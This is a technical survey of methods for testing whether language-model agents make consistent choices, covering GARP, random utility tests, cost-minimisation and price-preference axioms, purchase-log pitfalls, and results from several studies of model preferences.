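Models that look almost perfectly consistent when choosing between two goods can look close to random in a harder task. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) put moral trade-offs to 39 models in October 2024. Each model rated its agreement, from 0 to 5, with five statements about withholding the truth to spare someone's feelings, letting machines make moral decisions, using personal data without consent, risking harm to a few to save many, and restricting people's autonomy for the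 general good.

After one round in which the models could give any ratings, they completed 160 rounds with a budget. In the simplest case, all the ratings started at 0 and the model had 12 points to spend on raising them. Each step up the scale cost 2 points for one statement and 1 point for the others, so agreeing more with one statement left fewer points for the rest. In other rounds, some ratings started at 5 and the model spent points to lower them. Seror used all 32 combinations of starting points, with five sets of prices for each. The starting points had to vary because more agreement isn't always better, unlike more money.

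Language models often make arithmetic mistakes when meeting such a constraint, so Seror listed 100 randomly drawn sets of ratings that met it and asked the model to choose one. Because the list left out so many possible sets, even a consistent model's choices might contradict each other. Seror compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated records of random choices from the same lists, rather than with a fixed cut-off.

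The published scores range from 0.167 to 0.417. Seven of the 39 models did better than at least 95% of the random records. If all 39 had chosen at random, about two would be expected to do this well, and the chance of seven or more doing so would be less than 1%. Some of the models were therefore probably more consistent than chance, though one or two of the seven may have been lucky. GPT-4o scored 0.333, and 30% of the random records did at least as well, whereas a slightly later version of the model scored 1.000 in Wang and colleagues' risk task.

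The two highest-scoring models, versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet, also left 27 and 22 out of 160 rounds unanswered. When a model refused or gave an unusable answer, Seror repeated the question up to twice and then dropped the round. The random records contain the same rounds, so the smaller number of answers doesn't bias the comparison. But these models may have refused the questions on which they would have been least consistent.

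Several models chose "Option 1" in every constrained round. Seror drew the options at random each time, so these answers counted as random choices and couldn't score well. One Mistral model described one of its answers as "just a random selection".

It is hard to tell how much of the poor performance comes from the models and how much from the task. Because the lists are incomplete, Seror regards the scores as a lower limit on the models' consistency. The study doesn't include a simulated agent that has a fixed ordering and picks its favourite from the same 100 options. If such an agent scored 0.95, a score of 0.4 would be very poor, but if it scored 0.5, the best models would be close to the maximum. The number of goods and the lack of an easy rule also matter. With two goods and two exchange rates, splitting the points in proportion is enough for a perfect score, but there is no such shortcut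 for a list of 100 sets of five ratings.

Seror also checked whether different models could share one ordering. He repeatedly mixed 20 choices from each of the seven models that had passed and sorted the models into groups whose pooled choices met a relaxed form of GARP. Depending on the pair, two models ended up in the same group in only 24% to 48% of the mixtures, even though the relaxed test shrank each budget to a third of its size. Answers from different models therefore shouldn't go into one record, even when the models seem to hold similar views.

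A model's direct answers may also differ from what its choices imply. In the first round, the smallest Llama model rated all five statements 0, meaning strong disagreement. But the utility function Seror fitted to its later choices implied ideal ratings between 2.2 and 2.8, near the middle of the scale. These estimates are rough, since no model satisfied GARP exactly and random choices would also average near the middle.

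Asking for valuations in money doesn't avoid the problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between keeping the first and swapping it for the second plus $10. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. An agent that estimates its user's preferences this way may therefore have no single ordering to act on.

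### Portfolios on a menu

The most recent large comparison, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), uses menus instead of budgets. In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster offered each of 12 models two portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and had it reply "A" or "B". A language model calculates a score, called a logit, for every word or symbol it could produce next, and these scores determine the probability of each. Buchanan and Foster read the scores for the two letters directly in the seven models with public weights. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking repeatedly.

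They then ran several checks, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows the scores on three of these checks for some of the models.

| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical options | Stable odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
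| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all 12 models were more likely to choose it. Their preferences over three portfolios rarely formed a cycle, with Claude 4.5 Haiku the main exception.

The models did much worse on features that should be irrelevant. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would have chosen each letter half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.009, which means it chose one letter more than 99% of the time. Every model with public weights except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

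Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does no harm when the options are identical. It does affect how the transitivity scores should be read. They presented each menu in both orders and averaged the results to remove the effect of position before looking for cycles. An agent that books a flight or buys a fund normally sees the options in only one order, so its actual choices among similar options could form more cycles than these scores suggest.

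The last column shows how far each model departed from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The researchers added a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a threefold change, so odds of 3 to 1 in favor of A could become even or rise to 9 to 1. Gemma 4's score corresponds to about a fifteenfold change.

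This is stricter than the menu rule for a single ordering, which is broken only if the added option reverses the choice. If a model chooses A 99.9% of the time, it will still choose A more than 98% of the time after a 15-fold drop in the odds. Buchanan and Foster find that the models' rankings are fairly stable, although the strength of their preferences varies, and that this instability shows only when two options are almost equally good.

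They also estimated each model's risk aversion. All 12 models were risk averse, but the estimates varied by a factor of nearly four. For example, one portfolio might return 8% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 12% with a standard deviation of 25%. The estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) leans towards the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 (8B) towards the safer one. A principal who switches models may therefore get a different investment policy from the same instructions, even if both models are consistent.

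The test excluded models that reason at length before answering and required the rest to reply with one letter, which left no room for reasoning. Buchanan and Foster compare these answers to fast, intuitive human judgments. An agent that works through its options before buying may be more consistent or less so.

### Frontier models of 2026

A short search in October 2026 found no published budget-line test of that year's frontier models. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are a poor guide to them, because the evidence on how consistency changes as models improve is mixed. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the larger models were more consistent and less sensitive to the format. But *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper reporting experiments on several families of models, finds that answers to tasks about preferences are more human-like in larger or more advanced models. People were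 less consistent than GPT-3.5 in the original experiment, so a more human-like model might score lower.

*EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence on how newer agents respond to budgets, though it doesn't test GARP. Its agents work on research tasks and can use cheap evidence or pay for deeper research. On 115 tasks that required the deeper research, GPT-5.4 rarely paid for it, even when the budget was large enough to cover it. On 72 tasks that needed only cheap evidence, all three models tested spent more as the budget grew. With the largest budget, the Gemini model bought unnecessary deep research in 19.4% of cases.

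An agent can make both of these mistakes without violating GARP, because always refusing the expensive option and always spending more when the budget is larger are each consistent with some preference ordering. A budget-line test of a 2026 model would also need a check of whether the purchases were useful to the principal.

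## Testing an agent whose answers vary between runs

GARP applies to a record with one chosen bundle per budget. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it normally samples the tokens of its answer at random. If a tester gives an agent each budget 100 times, there is no obvious single record to check. The tester can treat each run as a separate agent, reduce the answers for each budget to an average or most frequent choice, or test the whole distribution of answers. These methods can give opposite results on the same data.

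### Each run as a separate agent

Chen and colleagues calculated a separate CCEI for each of their 100 runs of GPT-3.5. Scoring each run separately makes sense when something links the answers within it, such as a continuing conversation or a memory of past orders.

If every order starts a new session, the agent's answers on different budgets are independent. The tester can then build many records, each by drawing one answer per budget at random, and report the share that violate GARP. The principal's invoices are one such record, so this share is the chance that they will violate GARP.

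In the office's first two weeks, tea cost twice as much as coffee and then half as much. If the agent tosses a coin at the start of each conversation to choose coffee or tea, and buys only that drink throughout, every run is consistent. If it tosses the coin again for each order, a quarter of its two-week records contain only tea in week 1 and only coffee in week 2, and those orders contradict each other. Over 20 weeks of alternating prices, more than 99% of its records contain a contradiction.

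A tester can compare the real runs with shuffled ones, which take each budget's answer from a different run. If the real runs fit a single preference ordering more often than the shuffled ones, the agent follows one rule within a run and changes it between runs.

### Averages and majorities

Averaging the answers for each budget and running GARP once can hide violations, even though an average of affordable bundles is also affordable. The agent that tosses a coin for every order spends, on average, half its money on each good in both weeks. Those averages fit a stable ordering, but the agent never placed an order that split its money this way.

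Averaging can also create violations. The two buyers below are each consistent, because buyer 1 could not have afforded its week 2 order in week 1, and buyer 2 could not have afforded its week 1 order in week 2.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 2.5 kg tea | 1.5 kg coffee, 2 kg tea |
| Buyer 2 | 2 kg coffee, 1.5 kg tea | 2.5 kg coffee |
| Average | 1 kg coffee, 2 kg tea | 2 kg coffee, 1 kg tea |

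If an agent behaves like each of the two buyers half the time, its average orders are inconsistent with each other. Kitamura and Stoye (2016) note in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* that studies of average demand in effect analyse a single representative consumer, which requires assuming more than that each buyer is consistent.

Using the agent's most frequent answer on each menu creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent ranks three flights, from best to worst, as morning, noon, evening in a third of its sessions, as noon, evening, morning in another third, and as evening, morning, noon in the rest. It then picks morning over noon, noon over evening, and evening over morning, each two-thirds of the time. These majority choices form a cycle even though every session follows an ordering.

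When the answer is a single letter, a test at temperature 0 tests the most frequent answer, because the model always gives its most probable letter. For longer answers, the model picks the most probable token at each step, which may not produce the most probable answer overall. Testing an average or majority answer is appropriate when the agent in use also combines answers that way, for example if it generates ten answers and makes the purchase recommended in most of them.

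### Testing the whole distribution

A random utility model assumes that each choice follows an ordering drawn from a fixed distribution of orderings. The distribution has to stay the same across budgets, but the orderings in it can differ as much as they like. Kitamura and Stoye's test, which they published in 2018, checks whether any such distribution could have produced the observed frequencies. On the two coffee budgets it works as follows:

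1. Cut each budget line where the other crosses it. The pieces are called patches. Here the lines cross at 1.67 kg of each good, so each has a costly patch, where more than two-thirds of the money goes on the more expensive good, and a thrifty patch, which is the rest.
2. List every way of choosing one patch per budget and strike out the patterns that violate GARP. Of the four patterns here, only costly in both weeks is contradictory.
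3. Count how often the agent's answers fall in each patch.
4. Look for weights on the remaining patterns that are never negative, add up to 1 and reproduce those frequencies.

Only the patch matters for each answer, because every bundle in a patch reveals the same preferences. If 50% of the week 1 answers and 40% of the week 2 answers are in the costly patch, the weights are 0.5 for costly then thrifty, 0.4 for thrifty then costly, and 0.1 for thrifty in both weeks. If the frequencies are 60% and 55%, no weights can match them. These frequencies add up to 115%, so any pairing of the answers has at least 15% of pairs in the costly patch in both weeks, which is contradictory. With two budgets, the agent fails the test only if this sum exceeds 100%, and any sum above 100% is a failure.

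Suppose there are three goods and three budgets, and each good in turn costs twice as much as the others. Each budget then has four patches, which gives 64 patterns, of which 25 are consistent. Checking pairs of budgets rules out 37 of the other 39, and the remaining two are cycles through all three budgets.

Kitamura and Stoye simplify the list by assuming that nobody buys a bundle exactly where budgets cross. This assumption is reasonable for households but less so for a language model that tends to choose round numbers or equal quantities, since the coffee budgets cross where the quantities are equal. The tester can choose prices that move the crossings elsewhere or treat each crossing as a separate patch.

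Buchanan and Foster show that a model's randomly drawn answers to a single prompt always fit a random utility model, with the model's scores as utilities and the temperature as the size of the noise. Variation in the answers to one question is therefore not evidence that an agent fails the test. An agent can fail only across different budgets or menus, where its scores may change in ways that no fixed distribution of orderings allows.

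Even then, an agent can pass while choosing at random. A uniformly random spender lands in the costly patch a third of the time each week, so the two weekly shares sum to 67%, well below the limit. A model that always picks the first option from a shuffled list can also pass, because it picks every option equally often, which fits an equal mixture of all possible orderings. The test is useful for checking whether differences between independent sessions could come from differing but stable tastes. A principal who needs the agent to follow one ordering in all its purchases also needs to check the share of contradictory records.

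### How many repetitions

If an agent's true frequencies are exactly at the limit, a sample will exceed it almost half the time by chance. Kitamura and Stoye therefore measure the distance from the observed frequencies to the nearest permitted mixture and compare it with the distances that sampling error alone would produce. They estimate those distances with a bootstrap, which redraws the observed answers many times. A simple bootstrap rejects consistent agents too often when the frequencies are close to several limits at once. Kitamura and Stoye correct for this by giving every consistent pattern a small minimum weight.

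For two budgets, a standard calculation gives the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of detecting an excess at the 5% significance level. The calculation assumes that the agent chooses the costly patch about equally often on both budgets.

| Sum of the two frequencies | Answers needed per budget |
|---|---|
| 105% | about 1,240 |
| 110% | about 310 |
| 120% | about 75 |
| 140% | about 20 |

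Kitamura and Stoye's simulations give similar figures for three budgets. In one case, the frequencies satisfied every condition on pairs of budgets but violated a condition involving all three by 10 percentage points. The test detected the violation 33% of the time with 100 answers per budget, 86% with 500 and 98% with 1,000.

The size of the excess also separates occasional random errors from a stable contradiction. An agent that chooses the costly patch 98% of the time in week 1 and 4% in week 2 has a sum of 102%, so as few as 2% of its paired orders may be contradictory. An agent that chooses it 95% of the time in both weeks has a sum of 190%, so at least 90% must be contradictory. A single run could show the same violation for either agent. When a run fails, the tester should repeat the budgets in the violating cycle and calculate the excess from the new answers only, because the original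 answers were selected for showing a violation.

The repetitions should use the agent's normal temperature. Raising it can produce more unusable answers, as it did with GPT-3.5. If the model's weights are public and its answer is a single letter, the tester can read each answer's probability directly, as Buchanan and Foster did, and avoid sampling error. An agent that reasons before answering or writes out quantities has to be sampled.

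### Why the computation grows, and what network flows change

The list of consistent patterns grows quickly with the number of budgets and can contain more than a billion patterns for seven budgets that cross as much as possible. Kitamura and Stoye build the list one budget at a time and drop a pattern as soon as it contains a cycle. In British household data with seven budgets and five goods, the longest list had 336,467 patterns, and building a list took up to an hour. The bootstrap then recomputes the nearest mixture for every redrawn sample.

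*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, by Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), avoids listing the orderings. For menus, it uses a known representation in which each ordering is a route through a network and each arrow along the route adds one option. Eighteen options have about 6.4 quadrillion orderings, but the network has only 2.4 million arrows. The test checks whether one unit of flow, divided among the routes, can reproduce the observed frequencies.

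A companion note, *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026), extends this to budgets. Each route removes the budgets in order, starting with the one that gives the agent the highest utility. The bundle chosen from that budget must be too expensive for every remaining budget, because otherwise one of the remaining budgets would give at least as much utility. In the coffee example, a route that removes week 1 first must use week 1's thrifty patch, and can then use either patch in week 2. For each patch, the total flow along the arrows labeled with it must equal its observed frequency.

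On a dataset of human choices among 25 options, the flow method reduced the time for a full test from 57 hours to 25 minutes. But Chang and colleagues prove that the menu version of the problem is NP-hard, and their networks grow exponentially. In the budget version, a network can have up to about a thousand nodes for 10 budgets, a million for 20 and a quadrillion for 50. The 50-budget design that suits GARP is therefore too large to test this way, and a tester is better off with around ten budgets and several hundred answers on each. The published timings are for menus, so the speed of the budget version has yet to be measured.

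Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They told each model that it was buying an Apple Watch for itself and had it choose from 8,807 menus drawn from 18 watches with listed prices. Each model answered every menu 2,000 times, with the options in a new random order each time. Existing methods did not finish the analysis in 24 hours, but a related method, based on inequalities instead of flows, took about two minutes per model.

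The test rejected random utility for both models, with p-values that rounded to zero. With over 17 million answers per model, even a slight departure would be statistically significant, so the size of the departure is more informative. The distance to the nearest permitted frequencies was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek. Spread evenly over the menus, these distances correspond to errors of about 10 and 5 percentage points in a choice between two watches. These errors are too large to be sampling error, but much smaller than those of a model that reversed its preferences from menu to menu.

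### Workplace decisions in the PrefGraph benchmark

PrefGraph is a software package for revealed preference tests. Its documentation includes a benchmark, *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, that applies a menu test and a random utility test to workplace decisions. It tests only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that also wrote the cases, and includes no human comparison.

The benchmark has five tasks with ten cases each. The model handles every case under five system prompts, which gives 50 configurations per task. Each task has five possible actions. In procurement, for example, the model can approve a request automatically, tag it, ask for quotes, escalate it or deny it. For each configuration, the model chose from all ten pairs of actions and from five sets of three. It answered once at temperature 0 and 20 times at temperature 0.7.

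| Task | Consistent at temperature 0 | Pass random utility test at 0.7 | Reversals when a third action was added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 88% | 54% | 3 |
| Alert handling | 92% | 74% | 2 |
| Content moderation | 82% | 60% | 9 |
| Job screening | 74% | 62% | 15 |
| Procurement | 84% | 61% (incomplete) | 8 |

The procurement results depend heavily on the prompt. At temperature 0, all ten cases were consistent under a prompt with explicit if-then rules, compared with seven under a bare instruction. Under a prompt that favoured automation, 90% of cases were consistent at temperature 0, but only 38% passed the random utility test. These percentages come from very few cases, and the random utility percentages imply that the test covered only 41 of the 50 procurement configurations.

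Only 8 to 12% of the menus produced mixed answers over the 20 repetitions. PrefGraph concludes that the model is confident even when its choices contradict each other, and that the inconsistency is "structural, not noise". Whether this conclusion follows depends on the kind of noise.

Random slips that are equally likely on every menu can't explain the failures. If they caused all the mixed menus, the model would slip about once in 200 answers, and only 6 to 9% of 15-answer records would contain a slip. Yet 16% of the configurations failed at temperature 0, where there should be almost no random slips.

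Near-ties are harder to rule out as an explanation for the failures. When two actions are almost equally good, a small change in the menu could change the model's most probable answer, even at temperature 0. One wrong choice can be enough to complete a cycle, and if 10% of menus are mixed, a configuration with 15 menus has 1.5 mixed menus on average. That is enough to account for every failure if the cycles tend to pass through mixed menus, but the overall share of mixed menus doesn't show whether they do.

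The lower pass rates on the random utility test are weaker evidence still, because the benchmark's description mentions no allowance for sampling error. Suppose an agent picks one action over another 90% of the time, and this rate stays the same when a third action that it never picks is added to the menu. This agent fits a random utility model perfectly. But it passes an exact test only if its observed frequencies are identical with and without the third action, and with 20 answers on each menu they will differ 79% of the time.

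The pattern of the reversals is the best evidence that they have a structural cause. In one job-screening case, the model preferred a phone screen to putting the candidate on hold, but switched to hold when automatic rejection was added as an option. PrefGraph reports that extreme options often pushed the model towards the middle, which random slips would not do. In severe moderation cases, by contrast, the model sometimes refused every mild action. This counts as a violation under the menu test, but PrefGraph suggests it is better understood as a fixed safety limit.

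PrefGraph publishes the model's responses, so anyone can check the cycles. If the model gave the same answer all 20 times on every menu in a cycle, the contradiction is stable. A random utility model assumes that each answer follows an ordering drawn from a fixed mixture. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle of three pairs, so under this assumption the frequencies of those choices can add up to at most 200%. Three unanimous menus add up to 300%, which exceeds that limit, but three near-ties at 55% add up to 165%, which is compatible with a fixed mixture.

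## Testing purchasing and procurement agents

A purchasing agent works with actual prices and baskets, so it suits revealed preference theory better than a chatbot that answers hypothetical questions. Rawat notes that other tests of language models treat the prompt as a stand-in for the budget and the generated text as one for the bundle. But GARP assumes that the agent tries to get the most value from a fixed budget, and many purchasing agents are given a different task.

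### Which axiom fits the job

| The agent's job | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Get the most value from a fixed budget | Stock the kitchen with this month's $500 | GARP |
| Meet a fixed requirement at the lowest cost | Order 40 laptops that meet this specification | Cost-minimisation axiom |
| Buy what is worth its price and leave the rest of the money unspent | Restock the kitchen when prices are good | Price-preference axiom |

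Suppose the office needs at least 600 g of coffee and tea a week, including at least 200 g of each. In week 1, coffee costs $1 per 100 g and tea costs $2, and the agent buys 200 g of coffee and 400 g of tea for $10. In week 2 the prices swap, and it buys 400 g of coffee and 200 g of tea, again for $10. In both weeks, the other week's basket would have met the requirement for $8.

Hal Varian published a test for this kind of mistake in 1984. He designed it for firms that buy inputs to produce a given output, but it also applies to purchasing requirements. Under his cost-minimisation axiom, each basket must cost no more, at the prices the agent faced when buying it, than any other basket in the record that meets the same requirement or a stricter one. In symbols, pₜ·xₜ ≤ pₜ·xₛ for every observation s whose requirement was at least as demanding as observation t's.

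The two $10 orders also violate GARP, but the cost axiom is stricter because a single overpayment violates it, even without a cycle. Suppose coffee costs $1 and tea $2 in both weeks, and the agent pays $10 for the tea-heavy basket in week 1 and $8 for the coffee-heavy one in week 2. These choices satisfy GARP, because an agent with only $8 in week 2 could not have bought the first basket again. They violate the cost axiom because the coffee-heavy basket would also have met the requirement in week 1, for $2 less.

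A simple score is the cost of the cheapest qualifying basket divided by what the agent paid, which is 0.8 in both weeks of the original example. The amount the agent overpaid can fairly be called waste. Echenique's objection to that word doesn't apply here, because the requirement specifies what the agent had to achieve.

However, the axiom compares only baskets in the record. An agent that orders 500 g of each drink every week will pass, even though it always buys 400 g too much. A tester who can list all the baskets that meet the requirement should therefore calculate the cheapest one directly. The axiom is useful when the tester knows only that the principal accepted the baskets the agent bought.

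The third job arises when an agent has a company card and can decide how much to spend. *Revealed Price Preference*, by Deb, Kitamura, Quah and Stoye, gives a test for this case that compares sets of prices instead of baskets. Suppose the agent bought a basket at one set of prices. If that basket would have cost no more at a second set, the second set is revealed preferred to the first. Like GARP, the paper's axiom forbids any preference cycle that contains a strict step, which here means that the basket would have cost less at the second set of prices.

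For example, when coffee costs $1 per 100 g and tea costs $2 per 100 g, the agent buys 200 g of tea for $4. When the prices are swapped, it buys 300 g of coffee and 100 g of tea for $7.

| Prices per 100 g: coffee, tea | Cost of 200 g tea | Cost of 300 g coffee and 100 g tea |
|---|---|---|
| $1, $2 | **$4, bought** | $5 |
| $2, $1 | $2 | **$7, bought** |

These purchases satisfy GARP, because at the first prices the mixed basket cost more than the agent spent. But they are inconsistent if the agent values the money it keeps. At the first prices, it chose the tea for $4 over the mixed basket for $5. At the second prices, it chose the mixed basket for $7 over the tea for $2. If it prefers the mixed basket at the second prices, it should also prefer it at the first prices, when the basket costs less and the tea costs more.

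Dziewulski and colleagues report that a record satisfies the price-preference axiom exactly when some utility function explains all the purchases by weighing the goods against the money spent. The function must rise with every quantity and fall with total spending. If the agent spends the same amount every time, the price-preference axiom and GARP involve the same comparisons and give the same result, so the choice between them matters only when spending varies.

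The argument also assumes that the agent was free to spend more than it did. If it had only $4 to spend at the first prices, it could not have bought the $5 basket, and its purchases wouldn't contradict each other. A tester should therefore set the same spending limit for every order.

The price axiom can also replace GARP in Kitamura and Stoye's test, which handles answers that vary between runs. *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2018) makes this substitution, using the price axiom to decide which patterns of choice to keep.

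### Delivery fees, discounts and whole packs

The amount a shop charges often differs from the total of unit prices multiplied by quantities. Suppose one seller offers coffee at $10 a kilo, another offers tea at $9 a kilo, and each charges $8 for delivery. An agent with $50 buys 4 kg of coffee for $48. The next week, delivery is free, coffee costs $9 and tea costs $10, and the agent buys 2 kg of each for $38.

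With two delivery fees, the mixed basket would have cost $54 in the first week, which was more than the agent had. A tester who looks only at unit prices will miss this and find a contradiction in the agent's choices, because the mixed basket seems to have been $2 cheaper than the coffee in the first week and the coffee was $2 cheaper in the second.

The remedy is to work out what each recorded basket would have cost at every checkout, including fees and discounts. The agent's choice at a checkout is revealed preferred to every basket it could have afforded there. The preference is strict if the agent could also have afforded a basket with everything in the rejected one and more. Quah and Tang cite extensions of Afriat's theorem to general budget sets by Forges and Minelli in 2009 and by Nishimura and colleagues in 2017.

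Some checkout rules make a larger order cheaper than a smaller one. If coffee costs $10 a kilo and delivery costs $5 on orders below $30, then 2.8 kg costs $33 and 3 kg costs $30. An agent that orders 2.8 kg pays more for less coffee, which is a mistake under any preference for more coffee. An agent with $32 can't order 2.8 kg, but it can order 3 kg, so the tester should treat 2.8 kg as affordable.

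When goods come only in whole packs, the tester can count leftover money as part of each basket, as long as the principal gets it back and values it.

Discounts also affect whether consistent choices always fit a preference for mixtures. Quah and Tang's condition for this is that a blend of two unaffordable baskets is never affordable. A discount that applies only to additional units meets this condition, as does a fixed delivery fee from each seller, but a discount on the whole order may not. Suppose coffee costs $10 a kilo, or $6 a kilo on orders of at least 5 kg. An agent with $40 can't afford 4.5 kg, which costs $45, or 7 kg, which costs $42. But it can afford the amount halfway between them, 5.75 kg, which costs $34.50. With such discounts, choices can fit a stable ordering without fitting one that favours mixtures.

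### A test for an agent that shops from a catalogue

The following test suits an agent that receives a budget and buys several goods from an online catalogue.

1. Write one brief and use it for every order. It should state who the goods are for, what is already in stock, how long the goods keep and what happens to unspent money.
2. Choose three goods that the agent can buy in varying amounts, and describe them in the same words every time. State their quality in the brief. If the agent takes a high price as a sign of quality, its ranking of the baskets will change with the prices.
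3. Draw 50 sets of prices and budgets at random, and shuffle the order of the listings each time.
4. Start a new session for each order, and let the agent use its normal tools up to the point of payment. Save the catalogue that it saw, the basket and the checkout total.
5. Check the spending first. Record how often the agent exceeded its budget, how much it left unspent, and whether a cheaper basket contained everything it bought.
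6. Apply the axiom that fits the job. For GARP, report the result with the CCEI and the Houtman–Maks index. For a fixed requirement, report the average and the worst cost ratio.
7. Calculate the power by sending simulated random spenders through the same checkout.
8. If the agent fails, repeat the orders in the violating cycle to see whether the contradiction persists.

The tester also needs to know how a consistent shopper would score, because having to buy whole packs and pay fees can lower the score of an agent with stable preferences. *GARP-EFM* (2026), a paper on improving AI models with revealed preference theory, describes a way to simulate such shoppers without choosing a utility function. For each budget, a program divides the money among three goods at random. It keeps the result only if all the purchases so far satisfy GARP, and otherwise draws again. The tester can round these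 purchases to whole packs and calculate their CCEIs. If the simulated shoppers average 0.97 after rounding, an agent that scores 0.97 has done as well as the average consistent shopper under the same restriction.

Some agents will pass because of how they work. Ford and colleagues describe a growing body of research in which an agent asks a language model how much the user would pay for various items, fits a utility function to the answers and chooses whatever maximises it. If the agent keeps the same function for every order, its purchases satisfy GARP automatically, even if the language model's answers contradict each other, as Ford and colleagues found. Testers should therefore check the language model's valuations as well as the agent's purchases.

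### What goes wrong with purchase logs

A principal could instead apply GARP to the orders an agent has already placed. This takes less work than running a test, but an order log usually lacks some of the information required to apply GARP.

The log may not contain usable prices. In their supermarket study, Chen and colleagues started with 6,144 shoppers who had bought both meat and vegetables in 24 consecutive months. They calculated each shopper's monthly price for each category by dividing the cost at shelf prices by the kilos bought. In their sample records, a shopper pays 30 yuan a kilo for meat in April and 20 yuan in September. Meat may have become cheaper, or the shopper may have switched from beef to pork. In the second case, a change in the shopper's choice looks like a change in price. An agent's developer can avoid this problem by saving the whole catalogue page with each order,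 including the prices of items the agent didn't buy.

Even with accurate prices, an agent's purchases can appear to violate GARP because it bought for users with different preferences. The office's two $10 orders, 200 g of coffee with 400 g of tea and then the reverse, violate GARP if they reflect one set of preferences. But if the agent placed the first order for a user who loves tea and the second for one who loves coffee, each user has only one purchase in the log, and a single purchase can't violate GARP.

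Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, shows how the number of users affects such a test. He repeatedly drew small samples from 26 months of grocery purchases by each of 480 American households. On average, two households' samples were compatible with each other 99% of the time. But when he sorted all the households into groups whose combined purchases satisfied GARP, two households landed in the same group only 37% of the time. That figure is partly due to his method, which puts each household in the first group that fits and so can separate compatible households. Still, the results suggest that a log pooling two users will often pass even if their tastes differ, and that a log pooling hundreds will probably fail. The tester therefore has to separate the log by user to learn anything about the agent.

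A single user's needs can also change, so the log should record the instructions and relevant facts the agent had when it placed each order. The tester can then compare only orders for which these match.

Stockpiling causes violations even when needs stay the same. Suppose coffee costs $6 a kilo and tea $8, and the agent buys 6 kg of coffee and 1 kg of tea for $44. The next week coffee falls to $5 and tea rises to $9, but the office still has plenty of coffee, so the agent buys 5 kg of tea for $45. The second basket would have cost $40 in the first week, and the first would have cost $39 in the second. Each basket was bought when the other was cheaper, which violates GARP. The violation arises because the log records purchases rather than consumption.

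Adding up purchases by month reduces this problem for goods that people use within a month, but leaves fewer observations. Crawford and Pless note that the opposite mistake, failing to stock up while prices are low, needn't violate GARP.

Departmental budgets can also explain the two $10 orders. Suppose the finance department allows $2 for coffee and $8 for tea in week 1, and $8 for coffee and $2 for tea in week 2. An agent that spends each allowance in full must place those orders. In *Observable Consequences of Mental Accounting*, Blow and Crawford (2026) work out what a tester can still check when a buyer divides money into separate accounts.

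In one version of their model, the buyer's preferences among the goods in one account don't depend on what the other accounts buy. The purchases in each account then have to satisfy GARP separately. In a looser version, a single utility function covers all the goods, but an extra dollar can be worth more in one account than in another. The Afriat inequalities become

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ¹ pₜ¹·(xₛ¹ − xₜ¹) + … + λₜᴹ pₜᴹ·(xₛᴹ − xₜᴹ),

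where the superscripts number the M accounts and each account has its own positive λ. With one account, this is ordinary GARP. With as many accounts as goods, it fits any record, so the test can never fail.

Blow and Crawford assume that the tester doesn't know which goods belong to which account. The tester then has to search for a division that fits the choices, and ten goods can be divided in 115,975 ways. Blow and Crawford suggest starting the search from a division that makes economic sense and choosing the one with the smallest Selten area among those that fit. A principal can usually avoid the search by getting the actual account codes from the finance department. A tester who chooses the codes after seeing the results can explain away almost any inconsistency.

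Finally, GARP treats prices as fixed before the agent chooses. This assumption fails if a supplier quotes a higher price because the agent reordered quickly, or a lower one because the agent negotiated. The logged price then applies only to the basket the agent bought, so the tester can't use it to calculate what other baskets would have cost. If the quote depends only on the size of the order, the tester can use checkout totals instead. If it depends on the agent's past behaviour or bargaining skill, the tester needs quotes for the other baskets from the same moment, or a test catalogue with prices that don't react to the agent.

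### Price sensitivity in hotel bookings and online shopping

Several large experiments have studied how AI agents buy things, but they measure price sensitivity, susceptibility to sellers or competence, not GARP consistency. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 language models choose hotel rooms in 3,600 tasks based on 179 real hotels in New York. Half of the tasks offered two rooms and half three. Kireyev varied the prices and other details at random and presented each task twice, with the options in a different order each time. He then fitted a logit model to estimate how much each feature of a room changes the odds that the agent books it.

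Price sensitivity varied more than tenfold among the models that responded to price. Kireyev calculated how much each model would pay for one extra point on a ten-point review score, starting from a $250 room. GPT-5.4 would pay $107, the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini $222, and the smallest version, GPT-5.4 Nano, $500. A company that switches to a smaller model to save on computing could therefore spend more on hotels. On identical tasks, the average booking cost $247 a night with GPT-5.4 and $393 with Phi-4 Mini.

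These dollar values depend on the format. A mild client persona raised the value for one model from $70 to $215, and asking another model to reason before answering lowered its value from $1,020 to $147. The ranking of the models was more stable across formats.

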